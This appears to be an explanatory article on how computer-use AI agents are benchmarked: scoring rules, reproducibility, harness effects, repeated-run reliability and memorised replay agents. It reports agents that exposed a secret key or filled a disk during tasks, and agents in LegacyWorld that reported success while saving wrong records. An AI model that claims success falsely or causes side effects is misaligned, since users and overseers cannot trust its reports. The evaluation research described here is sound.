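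Partial scores also depend on how much weight the designers give each checkpoint. In one task, an agent has to book the vaccinations a patient still needs. The record shows three doses of hepatitis B vaccine, but the last was given too early under the spacing rules, so the patient needs another. Opus 4.7 treated the course as complete, booked three of the four appointments and scored 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol typed the patient's name as "Jennifer" where the record had "Jeniffer", and scored zero.

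A clinic's receptionist could probably fix the spelling, but a missed vaccine could matter much more to the patient. A verifier that requires the name to match exactly can't account for that difference. Simular chose this example, in which Sai scored full marks, so it doesn't show how the three agents compare in general.

### Checkpoints that a script can't judge

OSWorld 2.0 checks results with scripts wherever possible and uses a model to judge the rest, such as whether an edited image meets visual requirements. The model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions and doesn't give an overall grade. Before accepting a checklist, the designers test it on correct results and on wrong results that look similar. Model judgements account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

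Before release, the designers also check whether the scoring script passes wrong results or rejects correct ones. A coding agent writes tests for the script, two people independently do the whole task, and several strong agents then attempt it. These trials reveal loopholes. For example, one task asks for the shortest walking route, but its script checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would also pass. When a script rejects harmless differences in formatting, the designers loosen it, clarify the instruction or drop the task.

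Binary completion, which counts a task as done only if every checkpoint is met, magnifies false failures. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of the checkpoints that an agent has met, and that these errors are independent. With 27 checkpoints per task, an agent that does everything right would have an average partial score of 99%, but it would be marked as failing about 24% of its tasks (1 − 0.99²⁷). Binary completion is harder than the partial score to inflate by accident, because the verifier would have to overlook every missed checkpoint in a task to count it as complete.

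### Scoring each subgoal

Checking only the final state can't show where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the whole run, including the screenshots, and decides which subgoals the agent completed.

To test the judge, annotators labelled existing runs step by step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. The judge cost less than a dollar per task. It agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, and a second person agreed with them 95.6% of the time. The judge was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, but the main results use human labels to identify those.

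Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks, followed by Opus 4.7 (76.7%), Claude Sonnet 5 (76.4%) and Opus 5 (75.7%). GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the judge, reached 74.8%, so it didn't rank its own runs first. These differences are too small to rank the five models. The judge's agreement on subgoals was 94.1%, but tasks have about nine subgoals each, so if its errors were independent, it would mislabel at least one subgoal in roughly 43% of tasks. Real errors probably cluster, and many wouldn't change whether a task counts as complete, but high agreement on subgoals still doesn't guarantee similar agreement on whole tasks.

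The two ways of counting again rank the models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of all feasible subgoals and Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%, yet Opus 4.8 finished slightly more tasks. The subgoals Opus 4.8 missed must have been concentrated in fewer runs.

The method shows details that a final-state check would miss. Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task but spent 59 steps on unrelated actions. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, often missed the button it was trying to click. Only 39% of its clicks made progress on a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 spent about 10 steps on it and Sonnet 5 about 40.

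Subgoals also have some of the weakness of reference trajectories. A language model wrote the first list of subgoals, and people corrected it. An agent that skipped one by taking a shortcut could lose credit for a correct result. Wang and colleagues present the method as a complement to final-state checks, which seems right, since each can catch grading mistakes that the other makes.

### How long it took and what it cost

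Two agents with the same score can differ greatly in speed and price. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on identical virtual machines and timed each run from when the agent received the instruction until it finished or ran out of time or steps. To save money, they used 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to preserve the ranking of agents on the full set.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash also matched Astra's best score of 91.6%, at $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71. Gemini and Astra both took about 127 seconds per task on average, close to the 112-second median for students who had never used the programs. The scores include partial credit.

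On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 75.0% with an average time of about 15 minutes. A higher reasoning setting added 1.9 points and took 35% longer. OpenAI had estimated Astra's time at roughly 40 minutes in a simulation with different settings, so readers need as much context to interpret a reported time as they do to interpret a score.

More reasoning can save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at low reasoning effort and took 492 seconds per task. At medium effort it scored 57.6% and took 268 seconds, because it stopped repeating actions that didn't work. Shortening the delay between an action and the next screenshot sometimes slowed agents down. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to a few milliseconds, Astra sometimes received a screenshot taken before a dialog box had appeared, and had to wait and look again.

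Price per attempt can mislead when most attempts fail. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per verified success, which is total spending divided by the number of completed tasks. Simular gives $15.70 per task for Sai and $26.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing these prices by the agents' completion rates of 28.25% and 23.14% gives about $56 and $115 per completed task, a larger advantage for Sai than Simular advertised. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking results and repairing failures.

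### Damage from unfinished work

An agent can meet every requirement of a task and still do harm along the way. OSWorld 2.0 describes an agent that uploaded a software project as asked but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. Another agent saw that the machine had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio. The benchmark reports such side effects separately, so they don't lower the completion score.

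Failed runs can do lasting damage too. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in old software for dental clinics, hospitals and accounts departments. They compared the machine's state before and after each run, and required the agent either to do the task correctly or to leave no unintended changes. They borrow the word "atomicity" for this standard.

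Each run has one of four outcomes. In a valid success, the agent reports completion and the result is right. In an invalid success, it reports completion but leaves a wrong record or returns a wrong answer. A valid failure leaves everything as it should be, and an invalid failure leaves unwanted changes.

| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
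| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 did no damage but completed only one task, which may be due to the shared harness as much as the model. Each agent had one attempt per task, and each task is worth 3.6 points, so small differences in score mean little. Stronger models than these were available when the study appeared in August.

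When Reintjes and colleagues replaced the experts' written instructions with ones a model had generated from a screen recording, Opus 4.6's valid successes fell from 78.6% to 50.0%. Safety, measured by the share of runs that ended in an invalid state, did not change and stayed at 10.7%.

In one run, an agent added a new patient to a dental clinic's database and reported success with plausible details, but it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Someone would have to notice this mistake before it could be fixed, whereas a failed run that leaves the database unchanged only has to be repeated. About one in eight of the successes reported by Opus 4.6 were invalid, as were two in five of those reported by Kimi K2.5, so a clinic that relied on the agents' own reports would not know which records to check.

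## Whether a result can be reproduced and compared

Suppose a second laboratory repeats the Windows tests on old dental and hospital software and finds that Claude Opus 4.6 completes 19 of the 28 tasks correctly, where Reintjes and colleagues counted 22. The two scores alone don't show whether the agent was unlucky, the laboratory installed a newer version of the software, or the laboratory's harness suited the model less well.

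A test is repeatable if another group can run it with the same tasks, starting conditions and scoring rules. A result is reproducible if that group then gets about the same score. Two agents' results are comparable if only the agent differed between the tests. A repeatable test can still give varying scores, because a model's output is partly random. If a company altered a benchmark and its agent scored 80% on every run, the result would be reproducible, but it couldn't be compared with a rival's 75% on the original benchmark.

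Outsiders can rarely repeat a demonstration because they don't have the presenter's machine, files and accounts. Benchmark designers try to make results easier to reproduce by controlling the machine.

### Resetting the machine

OSWorld runs each task on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. For the slides job, a test goes roughly like this:

1. The harness starts the machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its contents.
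2. It copies the task's files onto the machine, in this case the presentation.
3. It opens the presentation in LibreOffice Impress and waits for the program to load.
4. The agent receives the instruction and the first screenshot, and starts work.
5. When the agent stops, the verifier inspects the machine.
6. The harness discards the machine's current state and starts the next task from the snapshot.

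Without the last step, a second agent would find a presentation that already had the extra slides.

A task's setup can go wrong. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task in which the user wants a picture inserted at the cursor. The setup script presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor, LibreOffice, hasn't finished loading, the key presses are lost and the agent faces a different task from the one the designers wrote. LibreOffice could take a minute to open on newly started cloud machines, so scores depended partly on the speed of the computer, which the laboratory called "seemingly absurd". It has since changed the setup so that the script waits for each program to open.

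### Websites that change between runs

Restoring a snapshot resets the test machine but not live websites, which run on other people's machines. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet.

One benchmark task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. The scoring script checks for certain elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, an agent that finds the right hotel will still fail. Websites also sometimes remove a feature that a task needs, as speedtest.net did when it dropped an option to export results.

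Websites also block agents. XLANG Lab ran into CAPTCHAs and refusals from Google's search engine and several shopping sites. NBA.com restricted access by location, so an agent could pass a task in one country and fail it in another. Booking tasks can also fail because a campsite or restaurant has no free dates in the period the task allows.

Ten per cent of OSWorld is about 36 tasks. If half of them stopped working between two tests, an unchanged agent that had completed them all would lose about five percentage points. When two agents are about equally good, their ranking could depend on when their developers tested them.

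### Copies of websites and apps

Designers can avoid these problems by building their own copies of websites, though the copies are somewhat less realistic. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 such websites. Their layouts stay fixed, they don't block bots, and the harness can restore their contents. The designers also made the names, dates and amounts consistent across each task's emails, bank records and files. Some tasks still need the internet, so the benchmark has a separate offline subset that excludes them.

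Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the same for phone apps in *AppSim-Bench*. They show that a live app can offer different search suggestions on two devices, or a shopping cart on only one of them. They built simulated versions of 17 apps, including WhatsApp, Amazon and WeChat, and wrote 557 tasks for them. AI coding agents produced the first versions from specifications and screenshots, and developers then tested and corrected them. Before each task, the harness clears the app, restores its data and erases the agent's record of earlier work.

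Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks, 50.27%, but the next three models were within 0.72 points of it, a difference of four tasks. On live apps, a few changed screens could easily produce a gap that small. The apps here were simulated, so changed screens can't explain the gap, but it could still be due to chance.

The simulated apps include only the screens and functions that the tasks need. They leave out the personalised recommendations and changing advertisements that an agent has to handle on a real user's phone. Scores on these apps are therefore better evidence of which agent is stronger than of how often an agent would succeed on a real phone.

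A controlled test can still include a changing screen. The drifting advertisement in *OSWorld 2.0* and the messages that arrive during a task are deliberate disturbances, and every agent faces the same ones. But designers can script only the disturbances they think of, so tests on live sites, such as Online-Mind2Web, remain a useful check, especially if researchers run all the agents within a few days of each other.

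### The repair of OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, users still reported more than 300 problems. Many of the reports came from companies whose models the benchmark tests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months repairing the benchmark and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

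Many of the repairs made the scoring more tolerant. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the original script accepted only one of two reasonable ways to treat the empty line between them. For tasks on heavily protected websites, the team switched to similar sites, such as Ticketek instead of the ticket seller SeatGeek. It also extended the period for some bookings from four months to at least eight.

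The laboratory moved testing to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 machines can run at once. A full test that used to take more than ten hours now takes minutes, and groups that use the cloud service no longer depend on the speed of their own computers.

The most important change for comparing agents was that XLANG Lab began running them itself. To get a verified score, a developer has to give the lab the agent's code, which the lab runs and makes public. Before that, groups had little reason to report the faults they found in tasks. Some repaired tasks privately, and some changed them to get higher scores. Central testing prevents this only for developers who submit their agents.

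Repairs based on users' reports may also be one-sided, because a company has more reason to report a task that its model was wrongly marked as failing than one that it was wrongly marked as passing.

Epoch AI found that the maintainers had rewritten about 10% of the instructions since the release. XLANG Lab says that in the July repairs it mainly changed the scoring scripts and edited instructions only when it had to, but Epoch AI says that most instructions changed. Many people still call both versions "OSWorld", so readers may not know which version an undated score refers to.

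### Why repairs can look like progress

Scores from different dates are harder to compare when designers continually revise a benchmark's tasks, a practice Epoch AI considers highly unusual for a benchmark that is supposed to be fixed. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and ten of them have faults that make every agent fail. An agent that completes 60% of the 90 sound tasks scores 54%. If the designers repair the other ten and the same agent completes 60% of those too, it scores 60%. On a chart of scores over time, the repairs would look like six points of progress.

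Leaving the faults in place would be no better. An agent could honestly score at most 90%, and a developer could exceed that only by training the agent to reproduce mistakes in the answer key, such as the wrong median price in OSWorld's table task. The test would also still change, because the live websites it uses would change.

Designers can correct mistakes in a benchmark and still compare old and new results if they number each release and rerun older agents on it. If an old agent gains six points after a repair, readers know to discount a new agent's gain by roughly that much. The main obstacle is cost. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on *OSWorld 2.0*, or around $7,800 for one run of all 108 tasks.

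### How the harness moves a score

Two groups can run identical tasks and still get different scores because their harnesses differ. The step budget has a large effect, as the partial scores in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) show. Yutori also develops its own agent, Navigator n2.

| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
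| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 26 points with a budget of 150 steps, but the two are practically level with 500. Someone who chose the step budget after seeing these results could put either Navigator or GPT-5.5 first.

The amount of work in a step also varies. In these runs, GPT-5.5 and Navigator could take several actions per step, while Opus 4.7 could take only one. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that when Opus 4.8 was allowed to combine actions, it averaged 482 actions in 103 steps, and its partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. For Opus 4.7, the same change barely affected the partial score, which went from 49.1% to 48.9%, but raised the binary completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%.

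More reasoning can also have mixed effects. Steel.dev lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a partial score of 33.9% at medium reasoning and 41.5% at maximum, but its binary completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. That drop is about one task and could be due to chance, but the extra reasoning didn't help the model finish more tasks.

#### Tools and images

Extra tools can greatly raise a model's score on some tests but not on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model scored 42.6% on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, when it had only the image. It scored 86.2% when it could also run code and crop the picture. On GDP.pdf, a test based on professional documents, it scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them.

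The format of the material also affects scores. Databricks, a software company, measured 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 on the harder part of OfficeQA, which asks questions about old United States Treasury bulletins, when the model had to read the documents as images. Anthropic supplied extracted text and measured 67.1% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Similar choices could affect the scores of computer-use agents, which also read screens as images, although OfficeQA doesn't test computer use.

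A harness can account for most of a model's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored roughly 30% alone and 100% after NVIDIA added memory and tools. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, slightly below the 66% that Forlini reported.

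#### A small model that could click after all

A badly fitting harness can make a model look much worse than it is. The blogger andersonbcdefg found an example in Showdown Clicks, a test of about 500 screenshots, each with an instruction and a box marking where the click should land. General Agents, the company that made the test, had published a score of 20% for the largest Qwen-2.5-VL model (72 billion parameters). The blogger tried the version with 3 billion parameters and got 50%.

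The main difference was the prompt. General Agents had apparently adapted an official example that let the model scroll, drag, type and wait as well as click. The blogger's prompt allowed only clicks and asked for the location in a format that seemed to suit the model.

This comparison involves two different models, and the second prompt made the job easier by removing the other actions. Another of the blogger's results is more convincing because it concerns a single model. The small Qwen model had a published score of 27% on OSWorld-G, which also tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, but the blogger measured 43%. The 16-point difference is too large to ignore, although the post doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the other settings.

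Reading coordinates in the wrong order can also ruin a score. According to the same post, Google's Gemini models learned to give the vertical coordinate before the horizontal one. A harness that read the horizontal coordinate first would send most of their clicks to the wrong place, and the models would score as if they couldn't locate buttons.

The developer of a competing model has little incentive to look for such mistakes. General Agents' own models scored about 70% and 80% on Showdown Clicks. The weak incentive matters even if the company acted in good faith, because people tend to spend more time getting their own system to work.

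#### One harness or many

Testing every model with the same harness keeps conditions more equal, but that harness may suit one model's training better than another's. If developers choose their own harness, each model gets its best chance, but the score then measures the model and harness together. *OSWorld 2.0* took a middle course in its own tests, running Claude models with Anthropic's computer-use tool and having the other models write mouse and keyboard commands in Python.

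The score with a developer's own harness matters most to customers who will use that developer's product. It's safer for researchers comparing models to report scores with other harnesses too, because a lead that disappears with a different harness may have little to do with the model.

### Two launch scores from September

Anthropic reported on 1 September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and a binary completion rate of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0. Two days later, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Yutori lists both partial scores in one column, with Fable 5.1 first and Astra second.

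The two companies had run different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic used the August release with later repairs, including changes to task setup and scoring that it had reported to the designers. OpenAI used only the offline subset of the August release. OpenAI's launch table gives no score for Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, and the company says in a footnote that its figures for Claude models don't use Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

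Both companies do give a score for Claude Opus 5, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | all 108 | offline subset |
| Task files and scoring | August release with further repairs | August release |
| New model's reasoning setting | maximum | whichever scored highest |
| New model's partial score | 77.9% (Fable 5.1) | 72.6% (Astra) |
| Opus 5's partial score | 75.4% | 70.2% |
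| Lead over Opus 5 | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |

Fable 5.1 appears to lead Astra by 5.3 points, but each model beat Opus 5 by almost exactly the same margin. Most of this lead could therefore come from differences between the tests.

This calculation can't establish that the models are equal. The benchmark's designers ran Opus 5 on the offline subset with the official settings, while OpenAI ran Astra itself. Anthropic averaged five runs of each of its models. A 2.5-point lead may also mean something different on another set of tasks.

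Anthropic's re-runs suggest how much the repairs raised scores. According to Steel.dev, the company had earlier reported 70.6% for Opus 5 and 66.1% for Fable 5. On the modified version, the same models scored 75.4% and 72.9%, gains of about five and seven points. Some of that may be chance, and the repairs may well have made the benchmark more accurate. Anthropic was right to test the older models again and to warn that the new results weren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases.

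Opus 5 has at least three other partial scores on OSWorld 2.0. Snorkel AI measured 68.3% in an earlier run and now lists 77.67% on its leaderboard, while OpenAI's table lists 70.2%. These scores span more than nine points, which is wider than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra. Astra's score varies too, since Aggarwal and colleagues measured 75.0%.

Anthropic left Fable 5.1's production safeguards on and gave the model zero on any task where they intervened, which probably lowered its score. These zeros understate what the underlying model can do, but they are the right scores for a customer who will have the same safeguards.

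Steel.dev also ranks these results in one list, but it describes the conditions beside each score and warns readers about mixing releases. For example, it notes that the 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs on the offline subset. Comparing that with Anthropic's average of five runs would favour Google even if the tasks were identical.

Both companies have since released newer models. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced improvements in vision and other areas, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The September scores shouldn't be used to rank these newer models either. To rank any two agents reliably, one group would have to run both several times on the same benchmark release, with the same tasks and limits.

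### What a score report must state

A score means little without the conditions that produced it. Most of them fit in a short note, which should state:

- the benchmark's release number, the date of the test and any changes to tasks or scoring
- which tasks the group left out, and why
- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the treatment of tasks that safeguards blocked
- the harness, including the prompt, tools, screenshot size and number of actions allowed per step
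- the limits on steps, time and spending
- the type and location of the machines, and whether websites were live or simulated
- the verifier, including the name of any model that acted as a judge
- both the binary completion rate and the partial score, if the benchmark has both
- the number of runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them
- who ran the test, and where outsiders can find the code and logs
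- the score of at least one older agent under the same conditions, so that readers can separate a better agent from an easier test

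## Repeated runs, changed conditions and memorised solutions

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how reliably it will complete a user's particular task, even if the laboratory reports every test condition. An agent that completed 50% of the tasks in a test might complete that one every time, half the time or never. The average also doesn't show whether the agent could still complete the task if a button moved, or what it would do after a wrong click.

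### Two agents with the same average

Let p be the chance that an agent completes a task on one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. Two measures describe what happens over k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k is also the chance that a presenter who records k attempts gets a successful one to show. Researchers average either measure over the tasks to score a whole benchmark.

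Two agents can both complete 50% of a benchmark on average even if one always completes the same half of the tasks and the other completes each task half the time.

| | Always completes half the tasks | Completes every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
| pass^10 | 50% | 0.1% |

Someone making launch videos would prefer the erratic agent, because it would complete almost any task at least once in ten attempts. A business would usually prefer the consistent one, once staff had learned which tasks to give it. The erratic agent would be useful mainly for work that is easy to check and harmless to repeat.

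Researchers don't know p, the agent's true success rate on a task, so they estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, they count the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded and divide by the number of possible groups. With two successes in three runs, only one of the three possible pairs contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 33%. Squaring the observed success rate of two-thirds would give 44%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

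Real agents fall between the two extremes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3, which attempted each OSWorld task ten times. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36% (pass^10), so its results were mixed on about 42%. A company could have made an honest video of the agent completing any task in the 78%, but the agent also failed at least once on more than half of those tasks.

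A user can get the 78% only if someone works out which attempts succeeded. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a model compare summaries of ten runs and choose the best. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten single runs, and the chosen runs scored 69.9%, which is about half of the possible gain. Simular's 72.6% on OSWorld came from the same method, with five runs by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 for each task, so a single run of either model should be expected to score lower.

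Pass@k makes more sense for writing code, where it was first used. A programmer can generate ten versions of a program, run the tests and delete the nine that fail. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that calling GPT-4 up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, was about as accurate on a set of 164 programming problems as the best of the elaborate coding agents it tested. One of those agents cost more than 50 times as much. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) objects to using pass@k for computer use because each attempt changes the machine. If the first attempt emails the wrong customer, a successful second attempt doesn't undo that.

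Pass^k also has a drawback, since it falls as k rises for any agent that isn't perfect. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^10 of about 90%. The choice of k should therefore reflect how many times in a row the user will need the task done without a failure.

### Why an agent succeeds once and fails the next time

To find the causes of mixed results, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues changed one thing at a time and ran every OSWorld task three times. The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs.

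| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness in the model's choices | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
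| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Randomness in a model's output may explain why its results vary between repeated runs. A model gives each possible next piece of text a probability and normally picks one partly by chance. The researchers made three small open models always pick the most probable one, a method called deterministic decoding. They also stopped other requests on the same server from affecting the calculation. Two of the models became more reliable and one became less so.

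None of the three models became fully consistent. OpenCUA still averaged 25.9% on single runs but completed only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. Since its choices were no longer random, the remaining differences probably came from the computer it was operating, for example when a window opened a moment later and changed the screenshot. OpenAI requires some randomness for GPT-5, so this experiment can't show how the largest models would behave without it.

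The cosmetic test used two altered desktops. Both had the dock that holds the program icons in a new position and a different cursor size, icon style and time zone, and one also had different wallpaper. Each agent did one run on the normal desktop and one on each altered version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a net 20 tasks from the set it had completed every time, which is more than chance would readily explain. GPT-5's net loss of ten tasks could be due to chance, and Kimi's results hardly changed. Some of Claude's loss may not be due to appearance, because the new time zone might affect tasks that involve dates.

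Clearer instructions made the largest difference for GPT-5. When asked to make Times New Roman the default font, it changed the font for the open document, but the scoring script required a change for all future documents. Kimi interpreted "add a note" to a slide as a request for a comment, but the script checked the speaker notes. Both models' interpretations were reasonable. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction to state what the script checked for, and corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand.

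Part of this gain comes from faults in the benchmark. In one task, the user wants the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but the script accepts only three entries. When the rewritten instruction asked for three, the agent went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three, though it had become no more reliable at finding addresses. Clearer instructions could help real users less than these figures suggest, or more if those users give vaguer instructions than OSWorld's.

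Telling the agent what it had done wrong helped more than giving it a better first instruction. In another test, a model playing the user explained what was wrong after each failure and allowed up to five retries. Pass^3 rose to 63.2% for GPT-5 and 63.4% for Kimi, compared with 55.7% and 49.6% when they had the same number of retries but no explanation. However, the simulated user had access to the scoring information, while a real user would have to notice the failure first.

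Agents also choose different methods from run to run. After GPT-5 received notes on what had worked and failed in its earlier runs, its pass^3 with clear instructions rose from 57.6% to 65.1% over two rounds. With similar notes, Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. GPT-5 seems to have failed some tasks by choosing an unreliable method when it could have used a more reliable one, but notes from past runs don't help every model.

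### A script that never looks at the screen

Even a perfect pass^k would not prove that an agent can read a screen. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta showed why by building a replay agent. They ran a leading model on a benchmark and recorded the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a successful run of each task it completed. They put these recordings into a script of about one megabyte, which replays the matching sequence when given a task. The script receives no screenshots and makes no decisions.

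For the slides job, the script would click where the second-to-last thumbnail was during the recording, shift-click where the last one was, and choose the duplicate command. This works because OSWorld restores the machine to the same state before every run.

In a deterministic environment, where the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result, the replay agent's expected score equals the pass@k of the model that supplied the recordings. The proof takes three steps:

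1. If the library comes from k independent attempts at each task, it contains at least one success for a given task with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
2. A sequence that succeeded once will succeed whenever the script repeats it. If the library has no success for the task, the script fails.
3. The script therefore completes the task with the same probability, which is the model's pass@k. Averaging over all tasks gives the result for the benchmark.

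Since 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is never smaller than p, the script should do at least as well as the model it copies. A script made from ten runs of the erratic agent above should score about 99.9%, while the agent averages 50%. If the model has some chance of solving every task, enough recordings will bring the script's expected score arbitrarily close to 100%.

D'Oro and colleagues tested replay agents on two existing benchmarks and on their own, DigiWorld, which changes the starting conditions between runs.

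| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's score | Replay agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 phone tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld, the difference of half a percentage point is about two tasks, so the script matched the model but didn't clearly beat it. On MobileWorld, the script completed about eight more tasks than the model. The researchers left out the other 105 MobileWorld tasks because some needed outside services, some ran unreliably on their machines and eight were broken.

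Real benchmarks are only partly deterministic. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) replayed successful recordings on OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena and kept those that succeeded three times in a row, which was 64.4% on average. A replay agent will therefore usually score lower than in the proof, but on OSWorld it still did as well as one of the best models of early 2026.

This result shows that OSWorld scores don't distinguish memory from skill. That matters even if nobody submits a replay agent, because OSWorld's tasks have been public since April 2024 and solutions to them could have entered a model's training data unintentionally. The model's score could then rise without the model getting any better at using software.

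The result does not show that Claude or Gemini was replaying anything. Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of the tasks on DigiWorld, where blind repetition almost always failed, so it must have been responding to what was on the screen. The cosmetic test on OSWorld suggests the same about Claude Sonnet 4.6. Moving the dock shifts other things on the screen, which would probably spoil many fixed clicks, yet Sonnet's average success rate fell by less than three points when two of its three runs used altered desktops.

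Memory could still have helped with particular tasks. The drop from 70.6% on OSWorld to 45.7% on DigiWorld doesn't measure how much it helped, because DigiWorld has different tasks and runs on phones. To measure that, researchers would need to compare scores on the original OSWorld tasks with scores on new variants of equal difficulty.

### Changing the app between runs

DigiWorld consists of 15 Android apps that the Meta team built for services such as email, banking and food delivery. It has 387 task templates, for example "Send a certain amount to a certain person". Four features can change between runs:

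- the details of the request, such as $50 to Alice or $200 to Bob
- the data in the app, such as 3 contacts or 50
- the appearance, including colours, fonts and how closely items are packed
- the screen on which the agent starts

Together they give more than 3.2 million versions of the tasks. A recording of a payment to Alice is useless if another contact is now in her place in the list. The replay agent succeeded mainly on simple requests such as logging out, where the button stays in the same position.

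Because the variations are independent, researchers can change one at a time and measure its effect. Changing only the theme raised or lowered Claude's success rate on a task by an average of 16 percentage points, and changing only the starting screen moved it by 14. These figures overstate the effect of the changes, since most of the variation between versions disappeared in a separate analysis that allowed for luck in individual runs. That fits the OSWorld experiment, in which cosmetic changes had a measurable but modest effect.

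D'Oro and colleagues summarise their approach in five principles, which they abbreviate as PRISM:

- privileged verification, which means checking the app's internal data wherever possible
- realistic environments, with apps that look and work like real products
- integrity-checked configurations, so that every version of a task is possible, consistent and not already done
- sandboxed execution, on a closed system that the harness can reset
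- multifactorial variability, or independent changes to several features

The integrity checks are necessary because varying a task can easily break it. Before any agent runs, DigiWorld's software confirms that a user who has to send $200 has at least $200 in the account. It also scores the starting state and removes any version that already passes.

According to the team, DigiWorld follows all five principles and none of ten earlier benchmarks does. Some of these ratings are debatable. OSWorld gets full marks for running without the internet, although some of its tasks depend on live websites. The team marked another benchmark down for using purpose-built apps that aren't copies of real products, but DigiWorld's apps are also purpose-built. The principles are still a useful checklist, and the collapse of the replay agent's score is good evidence for variability in particular.

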